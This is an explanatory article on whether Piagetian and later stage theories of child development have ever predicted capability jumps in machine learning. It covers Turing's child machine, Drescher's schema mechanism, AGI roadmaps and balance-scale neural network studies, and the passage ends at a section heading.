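# Have child development stage theories ever predicted capability jumps in machine learning?

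## Stage theories and what would count as a prediction

In a stage theory of child development, thinking passes through qualitatively different forms in a fixed order. The best known is that of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980), who watched and questioned children and concluded that a four-year-old and a nine-year-old reason in different ways, and that no child reaches the later way without going through the earlier one. In machine learning, programs acquire abilities from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Sometimes there is a capability jump, a large rise in what AI systems can do over a short span of training, model size or calendar time. Since 1950, researchers have proposed several times that machines might develop as children do. It is a separate question whether anyone has used a stage theory to forecast a capability jump correctly.

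Stage theories would be useful if they could predict capability jumps. Companies choose an AI model's size and budget before they know everything it will be able to do, and they discover many of its abilities only by testing the finished model. If abilities arrived in a known order, a developer who saw one could prepare tests and safeguards for the next. A developer who found an ability missing could also infer that the model did not yet have the abilities that depend on it. A shared order would also be of scientific interest. Children and AI models differ greatly in what they are made of and how they are taught, so it would suggest that the order comes from the tasks or from learning itself.

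### Piaget's four stages

The ages are rough, and most of them come from *Jean Piaget's theory of cognitive development* (DeWolfe, 2024). The sensorimotor stage runs from birth to about two, and in it infants know the world by looking, grasping and sucking. New Learning Online's *Piaget's Stages of Child Development* reprints Piaget's account of a hidden-object test, in which he dangled a watch before a baby of about four and a half months and dropped a napkin over it just as the baby reached out. The baby withdrew its hand and did not look underneath, though it could pull a napkin off its own face. Babies begin to search for hidden objects towards the end of their first year. Piaget took this as the start of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

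In the preoperational stage, from age two to about seven, children use words and play pretend but have trouble with viewpoints other than their own. Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder sat children in front of a model of three mountains, placed a doll on another side of the table, and asked which picture showed what the doll could see. Younger children tended to choose the picture of their own view.

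The concrete operational stage lasts from about age seven to eleven or twelve. Its standard test is the conservation of liquid. An adult fills two identical glasses to the same level, pours one into a taller, thinner glass, and asks whether the amounts are still equal. Preoperational children judge by height, or sometimes by width. Older children say the amounts are equal. Piaget heard them give the same three reasons whatever the material: nobody added or removed anything, you could pour it back, and the extra height makes up for the lost width.

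In the formal operational stage, which begins at about age twelve, adolescents can reason from a hypothesis to its consequences. Inhelder and Piaget gave children and adolescents a pendulum and asked what determines how fast it swings. The candidates were the length of the string, the weight, the height of release and the force of the push. Adolescents at this stage change one factor at a time and hold the rest constant, while younger children change several at once and draw conclusions that the results do not support.

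### Four separate claims

A textbook from Oklahoma State University calls this a "staircase" model. It combines four claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others, and each would let a forecaster predict something different.

| Claim | Meaning | What a forecaster would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Every child goes through the stages in the same sequence and skips none | Knowledge of what comes next |
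| Change in kind | A new stage brings a new way of thinking, beyond more speed or more facts | A reason to expect a jump |
| Unity | One mental structure underlies many tasks, so a child masters them at about the same time | One test result that stands in for many |
| Precondition | Each stage builds on the one before and cannot exist without it | Grounds for ruling out later abilities while an earlier one is missing |

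None of the four fixes a date. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, quotes Piaget's view that the average age for a stage "may vary greatly from one physical or social environment to another"; only the order mattered to Piaget. Anyone who wants to predict when a machine will reach its next stage must therefore link a child's progress to some quantity that engineers can measure, which Piaget did not do.

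### How the claims fared

Unity fared worst. When a ball of clay is rolled into a sausage, children tend to grasp first that its amount is unchanged, then its weight, and then its volume, although the same mental structure should let them see all three. Piaget called such lags *décalage*, and in 1968 he attributed them to objects' resistance to the mind. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, finds this unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain how an object resists.

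The pattern was even more uneven across cultures. Winstanley recounts work by the psychologist Pierre Dasen in which Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children acquired spatial concepts sooner than Ebrié children, who came from a farming people in Ivory Coast. The Ebrié children were ahead on conservation, though less clearly. Training was also uneven in its effects, since practice on one class of tasks improved those tasks but not others that supposedly shared their structure. A child could be concrete operational on spatial tasks and preoperational on conservation of liquid, so any single test was a poor guide to the rest. As such results accumulated in the 1970s, researchers began to abandon Piaget's stage models.

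The evidence for a fixed order was better. Dasen, reviewing the research in 1981, found that a great majority of studies supported the sequence of stages. But Brainerd had already questioned the value of such evidence. Many of Piaget's sequences are what Brainerd calls measurement sequences, in which the later item consists of the earlier item plus something more. Multiplication of whole numbers is repeated addition, so we should not expect to find children who can multiply but not add. A researcher who did find one would naturally conclude that one of the two tests was faulty. Because the order follows from the definitions, no observation could overturn it. The same is true of Piaget's stages of number, in which children first learn to match two sets one to one and then learn that the sets still match after someone spreads one of them out.

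Brainerd also argued that a stage explains behaviour only if the theorist describes the behaviour, proposes causes for it, and measures those causes separately from the behaviour. Otherwise, saying that a baby sucks his thumb "because he is in the oral stage" adds nothing to the observation that he sucks it. George Coghill's stages of movement in salamander embryos meet this standard, because each accompanies changes in the nerves that an anatomist can record independently. Piaget offered no such measurement for his stages.

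Work on infants cast doubt on Piaget's timetable and on the tests behind it. Piaget dated object permanence to about nine months, but his babies had to reach for a cover and remove it, and perhaps they failed because they could not yet combine two actions. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) used a method that required only looking. Infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. An experimenter then placed a box behind it. In one event the screen stopped at 112 degrees, where it would have met the box. In the other it swung the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at the impossible event, as did the three-and-a-half-month-olds who had lost interest in the screen quickly. A control group of the older infants, who saw the same movements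 without a box, looked equally at both.

That result has its own critics. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, varied which event the infants had grown used to and concluded that looking times followed novelty and familiarity. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) were still examining what looking behaviour can establish, using 76 studies with 1,899 infants. Whichever interpretation of the screen experiment is right, the age at which an ability "appears" depends heavily on the test, so a forecast has to specify the test in order to specify a date.

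The claim that children's thinking changes in kind looked weaker once psychologists stopped averaging over trials. For fifteen years, the accepted account of how six- and seven-year-olds add small numbers was that they count up from the larger one, so for 3+6 they think "6, 7, 8, 9". Average solution times fitted this well. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) reports that when researchers also asked children how they had found each answer, the children described five methods, and most used at least three. They counted up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. On those trials, the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times, but on the others it never explained as much as 40%. Averaging had made a mixture of methods look like a single one. Siegler came to describe development as "overlapping waves", in which old and new strategies coexist while their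 shares change. *Learning in Waves*, in Science News, reports his view that the appearance of distinct steps is a statistical illusion.

Siegler's children could still change fast. In a study with Eric Jenkins, seven of nine children aged four and five discovered over about thirty sessions that they could add by counting up from the larger number. When the experimenters introduced problems such as 24+3, which are tedious to solve by counting from one, the share of counting trials that used the new method rose from 15% to 65% within two sessions. The choice of problems set off an abrupt change in one skill, without a general reorganisation of thought. Speed alone is therefore weak evidence for a stage. Psychologists later turned to a stricter list of eight signs of a true discontinuity, called the catastrophe flags.

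Researchers still disagree about whether children develop in strict stages or in overlapping periods of growth. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) fitted rival models, including one of each kind, to two yearly tests of 268 children aged roughly 4 to 11. They then checked each model against scores they had left out of the fitting. The patterns of change looked more like overlap, but the models predicted almost equally well.

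### What neo-Piagetian theories kept

From about 1970, psychologists known as the neo-Piagetians tried to explain the unevenness of development without giving up its order. Most of them turned to working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind and use at once. Juan Pascual-Leone proposed that its capacity grows from one unit at the age of three or four to seven units at fifteen or sixteen, about one unit every two years. If *M* is the child's capacity and *d* is the number of items that a task requires the child to coordinate, the child can solve the task once *M* ≥ *d*. A child with *M* = 3 can't solve a task with *d* = 4 but can once *M* reaches 4, so a steady increase in capacity can produce a sudden success. Children will solve two tasks that look alike but differ in *d* at different ages, which accounts for some of the décalage.

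This theory is more promising for a forecaster than Piaget's original, because a researcher can in principle measure *M* with one set of tasks and predict the results on another. It also weakens the case for stages. DeWolfe describes an alternative reading of Piaget in which attention and memory improve continuously and the stages are like marks on a thermometer rather than transformations. Anyone who applies the theory to machines has to decide what corresponds to working memory and show that they made that choice before seeing the results.

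Michael Commons defined stages by the task instead of the child. In his model of hierarchical complexity, a task is one order higher than another if it takes two or more actions of the lower order and organises them in a non-arbitrary way. Working out 3 × (4 + 5) as 3 × 4 + 3 × 5 is of a higher order than adding or multiplying, because it coordinates the two. The definition mentions neither age nor brain, so it applies to an animal or a program as readily as to a child. But it also builds the order into the tasks, so Brainerd's objection applies in full. Researchers can still test whether performance drops in steps from one order to the next, and observe when a given learner reaches a higher order.

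Some neo-Piagetians came to doubt that developmental theory should rest on stages at all. In *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, Dawson-Tunik, Fischer and Stein argue that stages describe development, but that a theory should centre on principles that explain and predict it.

### Three meanings of "later"

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In a training run, a computer adjusts those weights step by step on data. At each step it measures how wrong the network's outputs are, which is called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss is commonly −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss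 of about 4.6. Engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. Scale means the size of the model, usually its number of weights, together with the amount of data and computation used to train it.

A child has one age, but "later" can mean three things for a neural network. It can mean more training steps within one run, where checkpoints show a single network changing. This is the closest match to following one child over the years. It can also mean greater size across models. In that case, researchers compare separate small, medium and large networks after training, so no single network grows. They call an ability emergent when the small networks perform near chance and the large ones well above it. Finally, "later" can mean a later release date. Two products released two years apart may differ in size, data, training method and available tools, so an improvement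 between them has no single cause.

A jump along one of these axes need not appear along another. If only large networks can learn some skill, and they learn it gradually, no training run will show a jump, but a chart of finished networks by size will. Performance can also jump during every training run yet rise gradually with size across finished networks.

Psychologists can make a similar mistake when they test children of different ages on one day and infer how a single child grows. Demetriou and colleagues tested 425 participants aged roughly 4 to 17 twice, a year apart. At any one time, scores on different families of abilities had an average correlation of 0.54, much of it because older participants do better on most things. Participants' gains over the year had an average correlation of only 0.15. Abilities that rise together across a population may rise at different times in each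 member, and comparing models of different sizes could mislead in the same way.

### Five conditions for a prediction

Loose talk of stages fits almost any history of progress after the fact. A stage theory has predicted a capability jump only if there is a forecast that meets five conditions:

1. Its author stated it before anyone had observed the ability.
2. It names an ability, with a test precise enough for other people to run.
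3. It gives an order, a date or a scale for the ability's arrival.
4. Some possible result would show it to be wrong.
5. It does better than simple trend extrapolation, which means drawing a line through the earlier scores and continuing it.

An order is enough to meet the third condition, since Piaget claimed only an order. The fourth excludes measurement sequences because the definitions guarantee their order. The fifth is the hardest to meet because machines' scores tend to rise with scale, as children's do with age, so a forecast of further improvement is likely to be right under any theory. Demetriou and colleagues had this problem with children. Their model of change from one year to the next predicted scores better than assuming no change, but not reliably better than a model that used only age and demographic facts.

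The following invented forecast would count as a prediction. A laboratory has trained language models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion weights and plans one with 100 billion. On two-choice problems about designing experiments, where guessing earns 50%, the four models score 52, 53, 55 and 57%. Only the 30-billion model has passed a separate set of conservation problems. Before the new run starts, a psychologist publishes a forecast, arguing that concrete operations come before formal ones, that the 30-billion model has just reached the concrete stage, and that one more step in size will bring the formal stage, with a score of at least 80% on experimental design. A straight line through the earlier scores, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives about 59%. The new model scores 84%. The psychologist had to add the claim about one step in size to Piaget's theory, and that addition made it possible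 for the forecast to fail, as it would have with a score of 60%.

One forecast holds that AI is at the preoperational stage and will soon enter concrete operations, when it will begin to reason logically. This forecast was stated in advance and specifies an order. But "reason logically" could refer to many different tests, some of which programs passed decades ago, and "soon" has no end date. A good score on a logic test can therefore be taken as evidence that the stage has arrived, and a bad score can be explained by saying it is still coming. Someone could also predict improvement from the upward trend in test scores alone, without using Piaget's theory.

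## 1950 to 2018: child development as a plan for building AI

Most of the researchers who first brought child development into AI used accounts of childhood as a plan for building machines. Such a plan can contain a forecast, for example that a machine will gain abilities in a certain order, or that it must have one ability before it can have another. The forecast may turn out to be wrong once the machine is built.

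### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed raising a machine like a child, partly to save labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might complete a program that imitated an adult mind. He suggested programming a child's mind instead and then teaching it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again.

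Turing had already experimented with a simple machine that learned from rewards and punishments. He taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Rewards and punishments also carry very little information, so he wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language too.

Turing's proposal does not require the machine to pass through different kinds of thinking. He did not know where the lessons should begin. Researchers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or they could give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought they should try both.

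Turing did discuss a sudden change, but he took the idea from nuclear physics. In a small atomic pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, while above a critical size it keeps growing. He suggested that minds might behave similarly. Suppose each idea prompts *r* further ideas on average. One idea then leads to a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … ideas, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. The total is 2 when *r* = 0.5 and 10 when *r* = 0.9, and it has no limit once *r* reaches 1. A small increase in *r* near 1 would therefore have a very large effect. But Turing offered no way to measure *r* in a machine, and he said the comparison was not a convincing argument.

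Turing also predicted that by about 2000 a computer would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. This forecast was testable, and no program had met it by 2000. Turing based it on estimates of computer memory and programming effort, so he could have made it even if children did not develop in stages.

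### Drescher's artificial infant

Piaget's own theory reached AI largely through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the mathematician Seymour Papert came after working with Piaget in Geneva for several years. In its *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* of the early 1970s, the MIT laboratory wrote that its theories of intelligence had become closely tied to the study of children's development. Papert later supervised the doctoral thesis of Gary Drescher, who wanted to build an artificial version of the infant Piaget had described. The thesis, *Made-up Minds* (1989), became a book in 1991.

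Drescher had set out the plan nine years before his thesis, in *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.* (1980), which used Piaget's account of infancy as a "roadmap" for the program's development. Human infants learn slowly and make mistakes that look bizarre to adults. Without a description of normal development, Drescher argued, a programmer could not tell whether an artificial infant was making progress, let alone correct it. He treated Piaget's theory as a plausible hypothesis and did not assume it was proven.

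The program, which Drescher called the schema mechanism, controlled a simulated robot on a seven-by-seven grid. *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1993) describes the robot as having a body, one hand and a field of view of five by five squares. Its ten actions were moving its hand in four directions, moving its gaze in four directions, and opening and closing its hand. The program received about 140 on/off signals, including one for a touch on the left side of the hand. At the start, it had no information about which signals were related to which actions.

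The program stored what it learned as schemas, each of which predicted the result of an action in a given context. It began with ten blank schemas, one for each action, and compared how often each signal came on after an action with how often it came on otherwise. The signal for holding an object came on much more often after a grasp, so the program created the schema "grasp → holding an object". This schema was unreliable because there was often nothing within reach. The program compared the schema's successes with its failures, found that it worked better when something was touching the fingers, and created a better schema, "touch at the fingers, grasp → holding an object".

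This method can only combine signals that already exist, and no combination of them could express that an object is still there when the robot looks away. Drescher therefore let the program create new signals, which he called synthetic items. Suppose looking to the left brings a certain object into view only a quarter of the time, because the object moves among four places. The schema "look left → see the object" is unreliable on average. But the object stays in each place for about 200 time steps, so once the schema has worked, it will probably keep working for a while. When the program found a schema with this pattern, it created a new signal that meant "this schema would work now". The signal could stay on while the robot looked elsewhere, so the program in effect represented an unseen object in a particular place, which is a simple form of object permanence.

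Drescher ran the program on a parallel computer with more than four thousand processors. The program learned to grasp objects, bring them to the centre of its view, touch what it saw and look at what it touched. It also created signals for objects that stayed in place while out of view. The publisher's summary of Drescher's *Made-Up Minds* describes this as replicating several early milestones on the way to the concept of a persistent object. The main run for the book stopped at about 7,400 schemas, when the computer ran out of memory, and the program never got past Piaget's sensorimotor stage.

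Robert Ramstad, then a student at MIT, rewrote the program from Drescher's published descriptions and ran it twenty times. He confirmed eleven of the twelve kinds of result he could test. He could not test ten other kinds, including everything about persistent objects, because they depended on a feature his version did not fully support. His runs also produced findings that Drescher had not reported. In nine of the twenty runs, for example, the program learned that a grasp is more likely to end with a closed hand if the hand starts open. This is because a closed hand in the simulated world springs open after three time steps, so a grasp by a hand that is already closed sometimes ends with the hand open.

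Ramstad writes that the original program, which started with almost no knowledge, learned in an order that closely matched the one Piaget had described in infants. But Drescher had used Piaget's order to guide his design, and part of it was unavoidable because the program could not create a signal for an unseen object until it had a schema about seeing that object. Brainerd's objection to Piaget's measurement sequences applies to this part of the order too.

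Drescher did not expect jumps either. He called the uniformity of a stage a "descriptive invention" and regarded a stage as the period in which abilities of a certain kind first appear in large numbers. He thought each improvement would be proportional to the power of the schemas the infant already had. That gives exponential growth, which becomes fast but stays smooth.

### Stages defined by how a program reasons

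In the mid-2000s, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed four stages of development for machines. The stages were meant for programs that draw uncertain conclusions from the information they have, such as Novamente, a system that Goertzel's company was building and teaching in a simulated world. Goertzel and Bugaj described each stage by what the system could do and by its inference control, which is how it chooses the next step in its reasoning. Turing had already explained that logic permits a very large number of steps at any point, and that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, even when both are sound.

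| Stage | What the system can do | How it chooses its next inference |
|---|---|---|
| Infantile | Recognise patterns and draw simple conclusions about its surroundings | By fixed rules that programmers wrote |
| Concrete | Use a richer set of mental representations and carry out longer chains of reasoning | By reusing choices that worked in similar cases |
| Formal | Reason abstractly and form hypotheses | By reasoning about which choices are best |
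| Reflexive | Understand its own workings in depth | By changing its own reasoning machinery |

The last column partly meets Brainerd's demand for a cause that researchers can measure separately from the behaviour. A programmer can inspect how Novamente chooses its inferences without looking at its test scores. If the system passed formal tests while still following fixed rules, that would be evidence against the theory. But the definition applies only to programs with a distinct procedure for choosing inferences, which a standard neural network lacks.

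In a talk published in a journal early in 2007, Goertzel (2007) placed Novamente at the infantile stage and estimated that, with a bit more funding, a "fully functional, artificial infant" was about one year away. He put the remaining work at seven to ten person-years, after which the team would start on the next step of what he called the Piagetian ladder. In the talk, he did not name a test that would show when the infant was fully functional. Because the date depended on funding, a missed deadline would not have counted clearly against the theory.

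Michael Commons, whose model of hierarchical complexity ranks tasks into orders by how they organise simpler ones, proposed a neural network design in the same decade. He wanted to stack separate networks, each handling tasks of one order and passing its results up to the next. One network might add and another multiply, and a network above them would coordinate the two operations. Commons thought that AI had failed to match human intelligence because its designers left out this step-by-step progression. His design implies that a stack with a missing layer should fail at every order above the gap. This implication applies only to such stacks, and it doesn't give a size or date at which an ordinary network would reach a new order.

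### The 2012 roadmap

The most detailed attempt to map AI onto child development came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) wanted to chart a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full breadth of human mental abilities. The twelve authors, including Goertzel, could not agree on a starting point because their projects began from different assumptions, so they settled on human development from birth to adulthood as common ground.

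The map by Adams and colleagues has two axes. The vertical axis uses Piaget's four stages to measure individual ability. The horizontal axis uses three ideas from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children gain from other people and their culture. Internalisation is the process by which speaking aloud turns into silent thought. The zone of proximal development covers what a child can do with help but not yet alone. Tools of intellectual adaptation are things a culture hands down, such as books and calculators. Adams and colleagues treat these ideas as successive stages, although, as they describe them, the three are different aspects of learning. A child can use a picture book and need a parent's help at the same time, so the horizontal axis does not give a clear sequence.

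On this map the authors placed what they count as seven test scenarios. They describe six in detail and add a seventh at the far corner:

- **Video games.** The system learns a wide range of games from the picture, sound and score alone, including games that its developers have never seen.
- **Preschool.** A robot or a simulated character plays with blocks and balls, talks with people and takes versions of the tests that psychologists give to young children.
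- **Reading.** The system works through the primary-school reading curriculum, beginning with picture books, and takes the usual assessments.
- **Stories and scenes.** It retells a story as a film, or describes a film in words.
- **School.** It joins a real high school class as a character on a screen and learns from the textbook.
- **Coffee.** A robot enters a stranger's home, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste. The idea came from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted that any robot would ever do it.
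- **Employment.** It can learn most of the jobs that people do for pay, a standard that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005.

In one of the preschool's example tasks, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam has left. The system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

Adams and colleagues also listed fourteen broad areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. They noted that theories of child development put competencies in an order, but concluded that a roadmap for AGI did not need one, because different projects were pursuing the same competencies in very different orders. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, usually started with perception and movement, while those whose projects were built on logic found it more natural to start with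 language and reasoning. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp, and Adams and colleagues wanted the camps to work together.

With this decision they gave up fixed order, the part of stage theory that could have supported a forecast. Fixed order would let an observer infer the next ability from the last one, and it had held up better than Piaget's other claims when tested on children. On the 2012 map, school need not come after preschool, and a system that fails at preschool could still succeed at school. A project could even skip the early steps, because in the school scenario the system receives its surroundings as ready-made symbols, and hidden human staff may do the seeing and listening for it. Progress is measured by how many competence areas a system covers, so one that did well in any half of them, across several scenarios, would have made "very substantial progress".

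The reason Adams and colleagues gave, that engineers pursue abilities in different orders, does not show that machines can acquire them in different orders. It would have been good evidence for Piaget's order if every project that began with reasoning had stalled until it added perception, but in 2012 no project had got far enough to settle the question. Evidence came later, when language models passed school examinations before any robot could reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a task Adams and colleagues thought most ten-year-olds could do with a little practice.

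### Ichise's reading of existing AI

In *Discussion about Artificial General Intelligence based on Stages of Development* (2014), Ryutaro Ichise of Japan's National Institute of Informatics used the 2012 map to ask how far existing techniques would go along Piaget's axis. Ichise matched each step of development to a kind of program. A newborn acting on reflexes resembles a program that follows fixed rules. A baby of four to eight months, who repeats actions and notices what follows, resembles a program that learns which events occur together. A child of two to four years, who is forming concepts, resembles a program that learns categories from examples.

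Ichise thought that deep learning could cover the path from raw sensation to these first concepts. From about age four, children also relate concepts to one another, and he believed AI would need logic-based methods that operate on symbols to do this. In the concrete operational stage, children grasp that dogs and other animals together make up the class of animals, and that if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. Inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples, might handle some of this. He left out the formal operational stage because he considered existing AI too far from it.

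Unlike most readings of AI through Piaget, Ichise's implies a definite limit. It places the boundary between deep learning and logic-based systems at the point where Piaget divided the preoperational stage in two. Deep learning should therefore have stalled at roughly the level of a four-year-old unless someone joined it to a logic-based system. Instead, neural networks trained mainly on text went on to solve problems about classes and relative size without a separate logic component.

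### DARPA's infant milestones

In October 2018 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, announced Machine Common Sense, a programme that supported two approaches. In one, systems would acquire everyday knowledge by reading the web, and researchers would test them with written questions. In the other, systems would learn from experience about objects, places and agents (people, animals or characters that act on goals), and would have to match what psychologists had found in infants from birth to 18 months.

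The milestones drew more on later infant research than on Piaget, particularly on the theory of core knowledge, which holds that babies are born with a few basic systems for understanding objects, agents and places. Many of the tests adapted the looking-time method that Baillargeon had used with the swinging screen. An AI system had to give a higher "surprise" score to a scene showing an impossible event than to one showing a possible event.

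The results on agents were poor. Researchers at New York University, supported by the programme, showed the same kind of simple animations to 11-month-old infants and leading neural networks. After a character had repeatedly gone to one of two objects and the objects had swapped places, the infants expected it to go to the same object rather than the old location. They also expected characters to take efficient routes to their goals. The networks did not reproduce this pattern. Over the same years, language models improved quickly on written common-sense questions, so machines could make progress on adult questions without first passing the infant tests.

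### The proposals against the five conditions

None of these proposals meets all five conditions for a prediction. Drescher came closest among those who relied on Piaget, because he published the expected sequence years before the full program ran. But he expected smooth growth and had built part of the order into the design. DARPA's milestones were precise, but they were targets for research teams, and missing a target does not refute a theory. The table's scores for Turing and Goertzel apply to their dated forecasts.

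| Proposal | Stated in advance | Ability and test | Order, date or scale | Could prove wrong | Better than trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Yes | Yes | Date | Yes, and it did | No |
| Drescher, 1980–1991 | Yes | Yes, in a toy world | Order | In part | No comparison |
| Goertzel and Bugaj, 2000s | Yes | No precise test | Order and date | Hardly | No comparison |
| Commons, 2000s | Yes | In part | Order | In part | No comparison |
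| Adams and colleagues, 2012 | No forecast | Yes, in outline | None | No | No comparison |
| Ichise, 2014 | Yes, as a limit | No precise test | Order | Yes, and it did | No |
| DARPA, 2018 | Targets only | Yes | Infant ages | No | No comparison |

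## 1988 to 2009: testing small neural networks for stages

In the late 1980s, psychologists began training small neural networks on problems they had already given to children, which let them compare the two step by step. Much of this work used the balance scale, a task on which children's mistakes follow a well-documented sequence. Networks learn through many small adjustments, and the psychologists wanted to know whether they would still follow the children's sequence and move suddenly from one step to the next.

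### The balance scale and Siegler's rules

Inhelder and Piaget introduced the task. An experimenter holds a beam still and puts identical weights on one of the evenly spaced pegs on each side of its centre. A child says which side would go down if the beam were released, or whether it would balance. The side with the greater torque goes down. Torque here is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the centre. With three weights on the second peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right, the torques are 6 and 8, so the right side goes down.

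In 1976 Siegler proposed that children follow one of four rules, and that they adopt them in this order:

- **Rule I.** Compare the numbers of weights and ignore distance.
- **Rule II.** Compare the numbers of weights, and compare distances only if the numbers are equal.
- **Rule III.** Always consider both, but guess or muddle through when they point to different sides.
- **Rule IV.** Compare the torques.

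In the example, children using Rule I or II say the left side goes down because it has more weights. Children using Rule III guess among three answers and are right about a third of the time, while those using Rule IV are always right. This problem cannot distinguish Rule I from Rule II, which differ only when both sides have the same number of weights. With three weights on the second peg of one side and three on the fourth peg of the other, Rule I gives "balance" and Rule II gives the correct side. Siegler therefore used six types of problem and inferred each child's rule from the whole pattern of answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each rule would produce.

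| Problem | Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 on peg 2 | 3 on peg 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 3 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 on peg 2 | 3 on peg 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, more weights win | 4 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, greater distance wins | 3 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
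| Conflict, sides balance | 4 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

On conflict problems where the side with more weights goes down, children should do worse when they move from Rule II to Rule III. Someone extrapolating from their earlier scores would expect them to stay at 100%. A stage theory that implies a temporary decline can therefore, in principle, predict performance better than trend extrapolation.

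### McClelland's network

The psychologist James McClelland trained a network on this task in the late 1980s. *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes the network's twenty input units, each of which was either on or off. Five stood for one to five weights on the left, five for one to five weights on the right, and the other ten for the distances. The code did not include the order of the numbers, so the network had to learn that three lies between two and four, as well as the rule for balance.

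The inputs fed into four hidden units, the units between a network's input and output. Two received only weight information, and two only distance information. All four connected to two output units, one for each side of the beam. If one output exceeded the other by more than a third, McClelland took that side as the answer. Otherwise he took the answer to be "balance".

McClelland's training list included all 625 possible problems with up to five weights and five pegs per side, but repeated those with equal distances on both sides. These appeared ten times each in one version of the list, making up about 71% of it, and five times each in the other, making up about 56%. He reasoned that children have more experience with weight than with distance when they judge which of two things is heavier.

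In each round of training, the program drew 100 problems from the list and adjusted the network's connection strengths (weights) to reduce the error. The network was then tested on 24 problems, four of each type.

For about ten rounds, the network answered "balance" to every problem. It then followed Rule I for a while, passed through an unstable period of Rule II and reached Rule III. After that it moved in and out of Rule IV. After the opening period, its answers fitted one of Siegler's rules on 85% of the tests, compared with about 90% for the children in one of Siegler's studies. The program contained none of the rules. Its connections for weight became organised before its connections for distance. Learning about each was slow at first and then faster, because weak connections in one layer slow learning in the other.

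McClelland and Jenkins acknowledged how much this depended on two choices. If the training list had not favoured equal distances, the network would have learned about weight and distance equally quickly. If the hidden units had not kept weight and distance separate, its progress would have looked much less like a series of stages.

### A network that adds units

In *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena* (1994), Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt used a network that adds hidden units during training. It starts with four inputs, two outputs and no hidden units. The training program adjusts the connections until the error stops falling. It then trains several candidate units so that their activity follows the remaining error as closely as possible, adds the best one to the network, and goes back to adjusting the connections to the outputs. Shultz and colleagues compared the addition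 of a unit to Piaget's accommodation, in which a child's mental structures change to fit the world.

Eleven of the sixteen networks went through Rules I, II, III and IV in order. The other five stopped early, skipped a rule or went backwards. The sixteen networks added 24 units in total, and 13 of these additions came with a quick move to a higher rule. Networks often alternated between neighbouring rules before settling on the higher one.

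The order in which the networks learned the rules depended on their training. Shultz and colleagues used training sets in which nine out of ten problems had equal distances. In trial runs without this strong bias, the networks skipped Rules I and II and went straight to III and IV. The team later obtained the children's order without the bias by training networks on weight problems alone before giving them the full range. A rule-learning program that Pat Langley published in 1987 had neither the biased training set nor the early training on weight. It did not focus on weight before distance, and it learned rules that children never use.

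The children's sequence appeared in networks that had been exposed to weight earlier or more often than distance, so it does not follow from the physics of balance. A machine with a different training history can learn the same skills in a different order, which makes it risky to assume that an AI system will follow the order found in children.

The number of stages also depended partly on the scoring. Many sets of answers fit both Rule II and Rule III. When Shultz and colleagues applied Siegler's stricter criteria and scored these sets as Rule III, the most common sequence became I, III, IV.

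Even the networks that reached Rule IV may not have learned to compare torques. Shultz and colleagues credited a network with Rule IV if it solved at least 20 of 24 test problems, but a network can solve most problems by adding weight and distance instead of multiplying them. They calculated that adding always works on a scale of this size when the torques differ by five or more. It fails on some closer cases, such as three weights on the third peg against five on the first, where both sums are 6 but the torques are 9 and 5. In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007) trained networks of the same type and grouped their answers using latent class analysis, a statistical method. They found strong evidence that the networks could not master torque, although the networks did learn some of the other rules.

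### A test for sudden change

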